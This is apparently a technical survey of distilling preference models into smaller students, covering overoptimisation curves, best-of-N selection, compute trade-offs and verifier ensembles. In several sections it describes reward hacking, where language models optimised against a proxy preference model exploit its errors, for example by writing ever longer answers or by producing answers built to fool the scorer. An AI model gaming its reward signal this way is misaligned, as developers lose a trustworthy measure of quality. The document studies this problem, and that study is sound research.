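One assumption is that the test pairs resemble the answers the preference model will choose between. The *r* in the formula describes several answers from one language model to the same prompt, but many test sets pair answers from different models. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, the formula gives the preference model that did best on public pairs an *r* of 0.73 on those pairs, but only 0.27 on the language model's own answers.

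Wrong test labels matter less. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, measured accuracies of 75% and 70% correspond to true accuracies of 81% and 75%, and the lost gain is 15% instead of 17%.

A more serious problem arises when the size of the errors depends on how good the answer is. *Whether or Where?* (2026) keeps the errors normally distributed and true quality within fixed limits, but lets the spread of the errors vary with true quality. As N grows, the chosen answers converge on the quality level where the errors are most spread out, because a very long list contains many answers of every quality and the highest score comes from the level with the widest errors. If the errors are widest on bad answers, best-of-N selection ends up worse than picking at random.

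This could well happen to a small student, whose errors may be largest on answers unlike any in its training pairs. But the result applies as N goes to infinity, and a developer who picks from 16 answers may never see this effect.

The normal model also assumes that huge errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors have light tails, as normal errors do, loosening the penalty lets true quality keep rising. If the tails are heavy, some language models can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original. The preference models they measured appeared to have light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class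 of heavy-tailed scores. Whether distillation makes the tails heavier is an open question.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation with a set-up close to distillation. The teacher, a 6-billion-parameter preference model called the gold model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The students, called proxies, were preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 90,000 of these hard labels. The researchers then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

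The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: gold gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. In best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so the fit at high N was a prediction.

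Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β changed. This has a direct bearing on small students. If two preference models share the same α, the difference between their gold gains is

(β of the smaller model − β of the larger model) × *d* log *d*

which is zero at a KL divergence of 1 and grows faster than the distance itself. The smaller model looks nearly as good early in training and falls behind later. Suppose α is 1 for both models and β is 0.30 for the larger and 0.35 for the smaller (these coefficients are invented):

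| KL divergence | Gain with larger model | Gain with smaller model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 4% |
| 36 | 2.77 | 2.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.09 | 1.94 | 37% |

The gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 41 with the smaller model and about 106 with the larger one. Even if the developer stops each run at its peak, the gain is 28% lower with the smaller model. The fixed percentage loss in the normal model therefore understates the loss in long runs of reinforcement learning.

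Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in training, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. They interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to such answers.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so KL divergence does not measure the two methods on the same scale. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the gold score, so the penalty did little more than stopping training early would have done. The researchers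 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped a good deal, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not help.

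This let them test their suspicion that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever mix of size and data had produced that loss. If they were right, a developer could make up for a small student's size with more labels from the teacher, and the held-out loss would show when the student had caught up.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the gold score of best-of-1,000 selection against held-out loss and reports weak evidence that preference models with the same loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. This evidence concerns loss rather than accuracy, and it comes from best-of-N selection, which only picks from answers the original language model could already write. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never have written, and two preference models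 that match on ordinary pairs may score those answers quite differently.

The size of the language model had little effect on how far it could be optimised against a small preference model before its gold score began to fall. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they note that neither language model was capable of deliberately manipulating its proxy. Today's language models are far more capable, so this finding is a weak guide to current practice.

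The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. For the riddle, it scored an answer about a pothole higher (0.55) than "A sponge" (0.48). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want. A developer who optimises against the teacher will exploit the teacher's errors too. Because the experiment treats the teacher as perfect, the gap between a proxy's result and the gold model's best result overstates what the developer loses by using the student.

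### Aouad and colleagues' experiment

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with current models. Their gold model, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, labelled training pairs for three Qwen3 students and is 17 to 117 times their size. The pairs came from 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with 600 answers from a 4-billion-parameter chat model. For testing, the chat model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts, enough for best-of-N selection up to a KL divergence of 8.

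They also prove a limit on how much anyone can gain from a given set of comparisons. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

The two terms come from separate arguments. The first is that moving a distribution by K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), however good the preference model is. For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect preference model would achieve. The second is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. At best, one can pick the top answer from the roughly 2*p*M compared answers that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum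 of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

Only the smaller term matters, so more data will not help if K is small. More optimisation will not help if data are scarce, and it may do harm. The terms balance when K grows in step with log(*p*M). Since K is close to log N − 1 for best-of-N selection, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double N.

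The limit does not depend on the student's size. This favours small students, because a larger one trained on the same labels could not exceed it either. But the model treats each answer's quality as independent, so it leaves out all the knowledge of language, facts and code already in the base model. That knowledge would be a larger student's main advantage.

The experiments tested whether the best achievable gain really grows with the square root of log M. For each student and each amount of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the researchers found the N with the highest gold score. They then fitted a straight line against √log M, with a separate starting level and slope for each student. The table gives the share of variation that this line explains:

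| Student | Best-of-N | Reweighting | Best-of-N, noisy labels | Reweighting, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.2% | 99.1% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7B | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4B | 97.2% | 97.0% | | |

The reweighting method makes high-scoring answers more likely, as idealised reinforcement learning would. Each noisy label was drawn at random according to the gold model's probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same pattern held in every case, but for the 0.6-billion-parameter student a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels.

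These results show that more labels help students of all three sizes in much the same way. But each student has its own line, so a small one could follow the predicted shape closely and still end up well below a larger one.

The experiment also gave the students easier conditions than they would face in practice. The researchers used the gold score to choose the best N, so they always stopped at the peak, but a developer who sees only the student's score would not know where the peak was. The reweighting method uses the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so it cannot produce the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning might. Aouad and colleagues list actual language model training and human preferences as future work. They also found that the gold scores for their four example prompts were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

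### Tests against a held-out judge

A developer who has human labels but no gold model needs another check. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained language models against one preference model and used the other only to measure the results.

When both preference models had 52 billion parameters, their scores agreed until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit errors in the preference model it was trained against.

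Bai and colleagues then trained seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, once against a 52-billion-parameter preference model and once against a preference model of the language model's own size. They scored both sets with a held-out 52-billion-parameter model. The language models trained against the smaller preference models eventually did poorly, and the researchers conclude that larger preference models are more robust.

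This agrees with the fall in β that Gao and colleagues found, and it comes from human labels. But the test has weaknesses. Models of 52 billion parameters had written almost all the answers used to train the preference models, so answers from much smaller language models were unlike most of the preference models' training data. Some of those training runs became unstable and ended early. Bai and colleagues also warn that their two preference models may share errors, as models with the same pretraining did in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

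Even a large preference model's scores can overstate how much a language model has improved. When crowdworkers compared versions of a 52-billion-parameter language model from different points in training, they found that it had improved, but clearly less than the scores implied. Much of the difference arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to measure the scores.

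Better answers are also harder to tell apart. The final preference model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the original language model, 70% of pairs from best-of-N selection and 67% of pairs from models trained by reinforcement learning. A student's accuracy on the original held-out data will therefore tend to be higher than its accuracy on answers from later in training.

### Best-of-N selection by model size in mathematics

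Mathematics problems offer a better standard of truth because an answer is either correct or not. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to score each step of a solution and rated the whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. They labelled each step by sampling many continuations from it and checking how many reached the correct answer. They did not use a larger preference model, so the experiment measures the effect of size without distillation.

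They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. They then used each one to select among solutions from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. On its own, that language model solved 78.1% of GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 29.4% of MATH500 (500 harder problems). The figures are averages over five runs.

| Size | GSM8K, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | MATH500, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
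|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 82.1 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 32.3 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 3B | 83.6 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 41.9 |
| 8B | 86.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 |

On GSM8K, the smallest model delivers between 50% and 54% of the largest model's improvement at every N from 4 to 64, as the normal model predicts. On MATH500, its share rises from 54% at N = 4 to 78% at N = 16, then drops to 58% at N = 64 because the larger models keep improving and the smallest does not.

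Zhang and colleagues describe this as severe reward hacking. The decline from 37.0% to 36.3% is within the variation between runs, so it shows that the smallest model stopped helping but not that it did harm. The 3-billion-parameter model matched the 8-billion-parameter one on MATH500 but trailed it by 4 points on GSM8K at N = 64. Comparing the sizes is complicated because the two smaller models started from chat versions of Llama and the largest from a plain base model.

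Even the largest scorer, with 8 billion parameters, gained nothing from increasing N from 8 to 64 when the solutions came from a different language model. That model solved 66.2% of MATH500 alone, and the scorer raised the result to 70.4% at both values of N. The scorer had been trained on solutions from a weaker language model, which may explain why the extra solutions did not help.

### Light and heavy optimisation

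The case for a small student is strongest when the developer optimises lightly. Picking the best of 4 or 16 answers changes the distribution of answers very little, and a student that is a few points less accurate then loses a moderate and fairly predictable share of the gain. The developer can recover that share by drawing more answers, which takes more compute.

Long runs of reinforcement learning are riskier. Gao and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found that smaller preference models are less robust, and the fitted curves imply that a gap that is barely visible early on can become large. In Bai and colleagues' experiments the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, but the 37% loss in the invented example could still occur within that range. A two-point gap on held-out pairs is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer planning a long run.

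But size is only one influence on robustness. *HARVE* (2026) tests how often eight preference models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters rank a good answer above one designed to exploit a preference model's weaknesses. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worse in most categories than a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model. Every model had at least one weak category, and an 8-billion-parameter model was right only 40% of the time in one category. Replacing a small student with a larger model from a worse training recipe could therefore reduce robustness.

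Retraining the student during the run should also help. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if a developer split a run into *k* equal stages and trained a new preference model on fresh answers before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold gain increases by

β × *d* × log *k*

Small models benefit more from retraining because their β is larger. In the invented example, splitting the run into two stages would raise the smaller model's gain at a KL divergence of 100 from 1.94 to 4.37 and the larger model's from 3.09 to 5.17. The smaller model's shortfall would drop from 37% to 16%. Bai and colleagues tested retraining with human labels. They compared two language models trained on the same amount of preference data, and crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included answers from later rounds over the one that used only original data.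 With distillation, the teacher can label the new answers, so retraining does not have to wait for annotators.

A developer can also use the teacher to score a sample of the language model's answers at regular intervals, and end the run or retrain the student when the student's scores keep rising but the teacher's do not. This applies the gold-score curve from Gao and colleagues' experiment to real training, with the teacher's scores in place of the gold scores. The check catches only the errors that the student added, not those it learned from the teacher.

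## What the smaller model saves, and what else the saving could buy

A student that picks slightly worse answers than its teacher can match it by choosing from more of them, but each extra answer takes compute. The total compute needed to reach a given quality of answer therefore reflects both the student's smaller size and its lower accuracy. How much of that compute a small preference model saves depends mainly on the size of the language model that writes the answers.

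### Two best-of-16 cases

A language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This rule of thumb covers both writing and reading. To score a 500-token answer, a preference model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 trillion operations, and one with 1.7 billion needs 1.7 trillion. If prompts are short, best-of-N selection costs

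operations = 2 × tokens per answer × N × (L + P)

where L is the number of parameters in the language model and P the number in the preference model.

The table compares two developers who replace a large preference model with a small one. Compute is N × (L + P), with parameters in billions.

| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8B | 70B |
| Larger preference model | 70B | 8B |
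| Student | 1.7B | 0.6B |
| Best-of-16 with the larger preference model | 1,248 | 1,248 |
| Best-of-16 with the student | 155 | 1,130 |
| Best-of-37 with the student | 359 | 2,612 |

With 16 answers, the first developer's costs fall to one-eighth and the second's fall by less than 10%. If accuracy drops from 75% to 70% in both cases, the student needs 37 answers to match the larger model's best-of-16 under the normal model of best-of-N selection, about 2.3 times as many. The first developer still spends 71% less than with the larger model, but the second spends more than twice as much, because a 70-billion-parameter language model has to write each of the 21 extra answers.

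In general, let T be the teacher's size, S the student's, and m the factor by which the number of answers has to rise. The student is cheaper at equal quality if m × (L + S) is less than L + T, which means

T > (m − 1) × L + m × S

When m is 2.3, the teacher must be larger than 1.3 times the size of the language model plus 2.3 times the size of the student. This threshold falls quickly as the loss of accuracy shrinks. The table starts from a teacher with 75% accuracy that picks the best of 16 responses.

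| Student's accuracy | Answers needed | Break-even teacher (8B language model, 1.7B student) | Break-even teacher (70B language model, 0.6B student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 18 | 3B | 9B |
| 73% | 21 | 5B | 23B |
| 72% | 25 | 7B | 40B |
| 70% | 37 | 14B | 93B |
| 65% | about 200 | about 110B | about 810B |

The second developer's 8-billion-parameter teacher is already below every threshold in its column, so a student that loses even one point of accuracy is not worth using. For the first developer, the student's accuracy could fall to about 66% before the saving disappeared.

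By the same arithmetic, a larger preference model can be worth the extra compute. With a 70-billion-parameter language model, moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter preference model multiplies the compute per answer by 1.8. If the upgrade raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, it takes less compute than drawing 2.3 times as many answers. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the same upgrade multiplies the compute per answer by 4.9, so drawing more answers is the better choice.

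All this assumes that extra answers keep helping. In the mathematics experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter scorer did no better on the harder problems with 64 answers than with 16, so drawing more would probably not have closed its gap.

### Memory, speed and price

Counting operations usually overstates scoring's share of the computing time. A language model generates one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory at every step, which leaves much of the chip idle unless it serves many requests at once. A preference model processes all the tokens of an answer in parallel, so the same number of operations usually takes less time.

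Suppose a written token costs four times as much as a read one. The first developer's saving at 16 answers shrinks from eightfold to threefold, which still covers 2.3 times as many answers. The second developer's saving shrinks to under 3%.

Memory is a stronger reason to use the student. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a common 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. A 1.7-billion-parameter student takes up 3.4 gigabytes and can often share a chip with the language model. A developer with only one or two chips may choose the student for this reason alone, before comparing accuracy.

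A model's total size can also be a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, so it needs a lot of memory but no more operations per token than an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning costs more to run than a preference model of the same size. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, it performs 50% more operations than a preference model that only reads the 1,000, and it spends most of its time writing. Distilling such a judge into a preference model therefore saves money even if the preference model is no smaller.

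### Training runs and the cost of labels

Pan distinguishes scoring during training, a one-time cost spread over all later use of the language model, from scoring at serving time, which recurs with every request. The saving is also proportionally smaller in training. For each token of an answer, the language model performs 2 operations per parameter to write it, a reference copy performs 2 to check how far the model has moved, and the training step takes about 6. The total per token is

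10 × L + 2 × P

For an 8-billion-parameter language model, replacing a 70-billion-parameter preference model with a 1.7-billion one cuts this total by a factor of 2.6, compared with 8 in best-of-16 selection. For a 70-billion-parameter language model, replacing an 8-billion-parameter preference model with a 0.6-billion one saves 2%. Small preference models have also proved least robust in long training runs, so the developer takes more risk for a smaller saving than in best-of-16 selection.

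Against any saving stands the cost of making the student. If the teacher is a preference model, labelling takes 2 × T operations per token and training the student takes about 6 × S. Each answer that the student later scores in the teacher's place saves 2 × (T − S) per token. With answers of equal length, the student has repaid its cost after scoring

answers labelled × (T + 3S) / (T − S)

A 70-billion-parameter teacher must score 200,000 answers to label 100,000 pairs. Using its 1.7-billion-parameter student instead recovers that compute after about 220,000 scorings, or 14,000 prompts with 16 answers each. If the student needs 37 answers per prompt to match the teacher, it takes about 17,000 prompts. A service with a million prompts a day would reach that number in under half an hour, but a single short training run might never reach it. For a dataset as large as Skywork's 26 million pairs,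 recovering the compute would take about 57 million scorings.

Labels from an LLM judge cost more. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had their judge assess every pair twice, once in each order, because judges, especially small ones, tended to favour an answer for its position. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made its labels agree better with people's, but it had to generate more text. They still estimate that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

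### InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model

OpenAI had to choose a size for its preference model early on, when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains why the company used a preference model with 6 billion parameters for language models of every size, up to 175 billion. OpenAI trained both the smaller and the larger preference model it considered on human labels, without distillation.

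A 175-billion-parameter preference model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. The instability mattered because OpenAI also used the preference model's weights to start the value function, a second network that its training algorithm, PPO, needs to predict the score an answer will get. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter preference models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong language models, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison of language models.

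By the rule of thumb, the preference model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and the value function performs about 6 because it is trained throughout. Using 175-billion-parameter networks for both, instead of the smaller ones, would have increased the compute needed to train the largest language model by about 75%. For the smallest language model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it would have multiplied the compute by about 23. These estimates leave out the ordinary text that OpenAI mixed into some runs.

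The 6-billion-parameter models had little visible room for improvement in accuracy. In a test with separate groups of labellers, they predicted their training labellers' preferences 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For new labellers, the models' accuracy was 69.6%.

One of OpenAI's reasons, the risk of an unstable starting point for the value function, matters much less now that algorithms such as GRPO don't need a value function. By 2023, opinion had also moved towards larger preference models. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that preference models at least as large as the language model often work better, though large ones commonly overfit.

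### Distilling many verifiers into one small model

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that uses far more compute for scoring and then distils the result. Weaver combines 33 preference models and LLM judges, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to pick the best of 100 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

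Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote for or against an answer. It assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent of each other among correct answers, and also among incorrect ones. Under that assumption, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both track correctness, so Weaver can estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. It uses labels for 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct answers. It then combines the votes into a probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

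Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter student on these probabilities, starting from the same encoder as Pan's larger specialists. They varied what share of each benchmark they trained it on. All figures are percentages of questions for which the method picked a correct answer.

| Test | First answer | Majority vote | Full Weaver | Student, 5% of data | Student, 20% | Student, 80% |
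|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 91.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9 | 47.4 | 73.2 | 42.6 | 52.7 | 71.8 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 87.8 |

With 80% of the data, the student keeps about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. It keeps between 85% and 95% of Weaver's improvement over the first answer, which is the gain developers use a verifier to get.

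The 99.97% saving covers only verification. The language model still has to write 100 answers, and including that compute lowers the saving to about 97%. The student adds only 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers, so shrinking it further would save almost nothing.

A more serious limit is that the student needs training data from much of each benchmark. With 5% of the data, it does no better than taking the first answer. With 80%, the full set of verifiers has to score four questions for every one left to the student, so most of the computation on the benchmark remains. The student saves a large share of the computation only if a developer has many more questions of the same kind, and these results do not show how it would do on a different kind.

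Weaver also shows that with better scoring, results keep improving as the number of answers grows, while majority voting levels off after a small number. Weaver's full system uses about 35 times as much compute as writing the answers alone.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can use the small model for most pairs and pay for a strong judge only where the small one is likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their small preference model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, and their judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

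How much a stronger judge can help depends on why the preference model is uncertain. It can't help much when the model gives two answers nearly equal scores because people would be split over them, but it can help a good deal when the pair is unlike anything in the model's training data. Xu and colleagues measured this unfamiliarity by how far the model's internal representation of a pair lies from those of its training pairs, and sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1 if the distance was above a threshold.

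Their RM-Bench results, scaled to 10,000 pairs, serve as an example. The third column shows the number of additional calls per additional correct verdict.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Correct verdicts | Calls per extra correct verdict | Time, as a share of judging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,800 | | 9% |
| 200 | 6,870 | 2.9 | 11% |
| 1,070 | 7,160 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 2,670 | 7,660 | 3.2 | 39% |
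| 4,410 | 8,190 | 3.3 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 8,810 | 9.0 | 100% |

For the first 4,400 or so pairs sent to the large model, each extra correct verdict takes roughly three calls. Beyond that, the average is nine, because the small model was already right about most of the remaining pairs. Sending 2,670 randomly chosen pairs would have given 7,350 correct verdicts instead of 7,660.

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. The method was still more accurate on RewardBench when the time was about equal. Sending the judge the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

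The benefit was small when Xu and colleagues used the system to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. On Arena-Hard, a chat test, the language model's win rate was 28.1% with the preference model alone and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons. But when the judge decided about 6% of comparisons, chosen at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%. Using a better judge should not lower the win rate, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

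The method does not carry over directly to an ordinary student. Xu and colleagues' model reads two answers together, so comparing every pair in a group of four answers in both orders takes 12 readings. They chose this design because when answers are scored separately, only the margins between scores have meaning, so the uncertainty of a single score is hard to define. A developer with an ordinary student could instead treat small margins as a sign of uncertainty, but this would pick out near-ties as well as unfamiliar answers.

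### Sampling a judge several times

The savings could also pay for running a mid-sized LLM judge several times on the same question and averaging the results. The judge can reason differently on each run, whereas a preference model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, for this purpose. For each prompt, it writes its own criteria, criticises the answers against them and rates each answer from 1 to 10. Adding up the ratings from several attempts gives a finer scale with fewer ties. In some runs, a separate preference model scored the written judgments and discarded the weaker half. The scores below are averages over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB.

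| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 27B preference model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 1 judgment | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 judgments | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 judgments, filtered | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered | 72.8 |
| Nemotron-4 preference model, 340B | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 71.3 |

The 27-billion-parameter preference model started from the same base and used all the compatible training data, so it makes a fair comparison. One sampled judgment is slightly worse than the preference model's single pass, and eight are two points better. If each judgment reads two 500-token answers and writes 500 tokens, eight judgments take about 12 times as many operations as the single pass. Going from 8 to 32 judgments quadruples the computation and adds less than another point.

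The averages don't show how sharply the results differ between tasks. On the part of PPE that tests correctness, the preference model scores 66.7%, compared with 63.2% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 filtered judgments. On RMB, the preference model trails by 12 points, 57.9% to 70.3%. A developer who mainly selects correct solutions would therefore use much more compute with DeepSeek-GRM and get a worse result.

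Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also trained larger judges in the same way, and found that 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched one from a 671-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. The smaller model needs less memory, but its 32 judgments take about 23 times as many operations, because the larger model, built on DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion parameters per token.

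How much repetition helps depends on how the judge was trained. DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points from eight judgments, while a more conventional LLM judge, built on the same base with all the compatible training data, gained only 0.6. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found little benefit in running one verifier five times with different prompts. On GPQA, their best preference model picked correct answers 58.4% of the time with one score and 55.3% with five, whereas five different preference models together reached 64.1%. Several small preference models with different bases may therefore be a better use of the saving than repeated scores from one, provided their errors differ.

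### Scoring with a language model directly

A developer could also skip the student and let a language model supply the scores. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using Google's PaLM 2 models. In the standard version, a language model labels pairs, and a student of the smallest size, called XS, learns from its soft labels and then scores answers during reinforcement learning. In the direct version, a prompted language model rates each answer during training. The rating is an average weighted by the probability the model gives to each number:

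score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The language model writes no text, so this takes about as much compute as running a preference model of the same size, plus the compute to process the rating instructions.

Human evaluators compared summaries from language models trained with reinforcement learning with those from a version trained without it. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's summary 74% of the time when training used direct scoring, 71% when it used a student of the large PaLM 2 model, and 68% when it used a student of an XS model. When they compared direct scoring with the student of the XS model, they preferred the summary from direct scoring 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, they preferred direct scoring to the version without reinforcement learning in 66% of comparisons, and preferred the student of the large model to that version in 63%.

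The direct scorer was itself an XS model, which Lee and colleagues chose to save compute, so its advantage doesn't show that large models beat their students. The 60% result is the most informative, because the labeller, the student and the direct scorer were all the same size, so the loss came from the distillation itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student goes stale because it learned from answers the language model wrote before training, while the direct scorer never depended on those answers.

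Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for small models on harder material. A prompted 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the student distilled from Qwen3-14B with the full recipe and 83.9% for that teacher. Zhou and colleagues regard direct scoring by large models as accurate but too slow and expensive for regular use. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the student halves the cost per answer. Under the normal model, it needs about 22 answers to match the teacher's best-of-16, or 1.4 times as many, so it is still cheaper on average. It would be a poor choice for answers like those in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, because a preference model that is wrong more often than right picks worse answers as the number of candidates grows.
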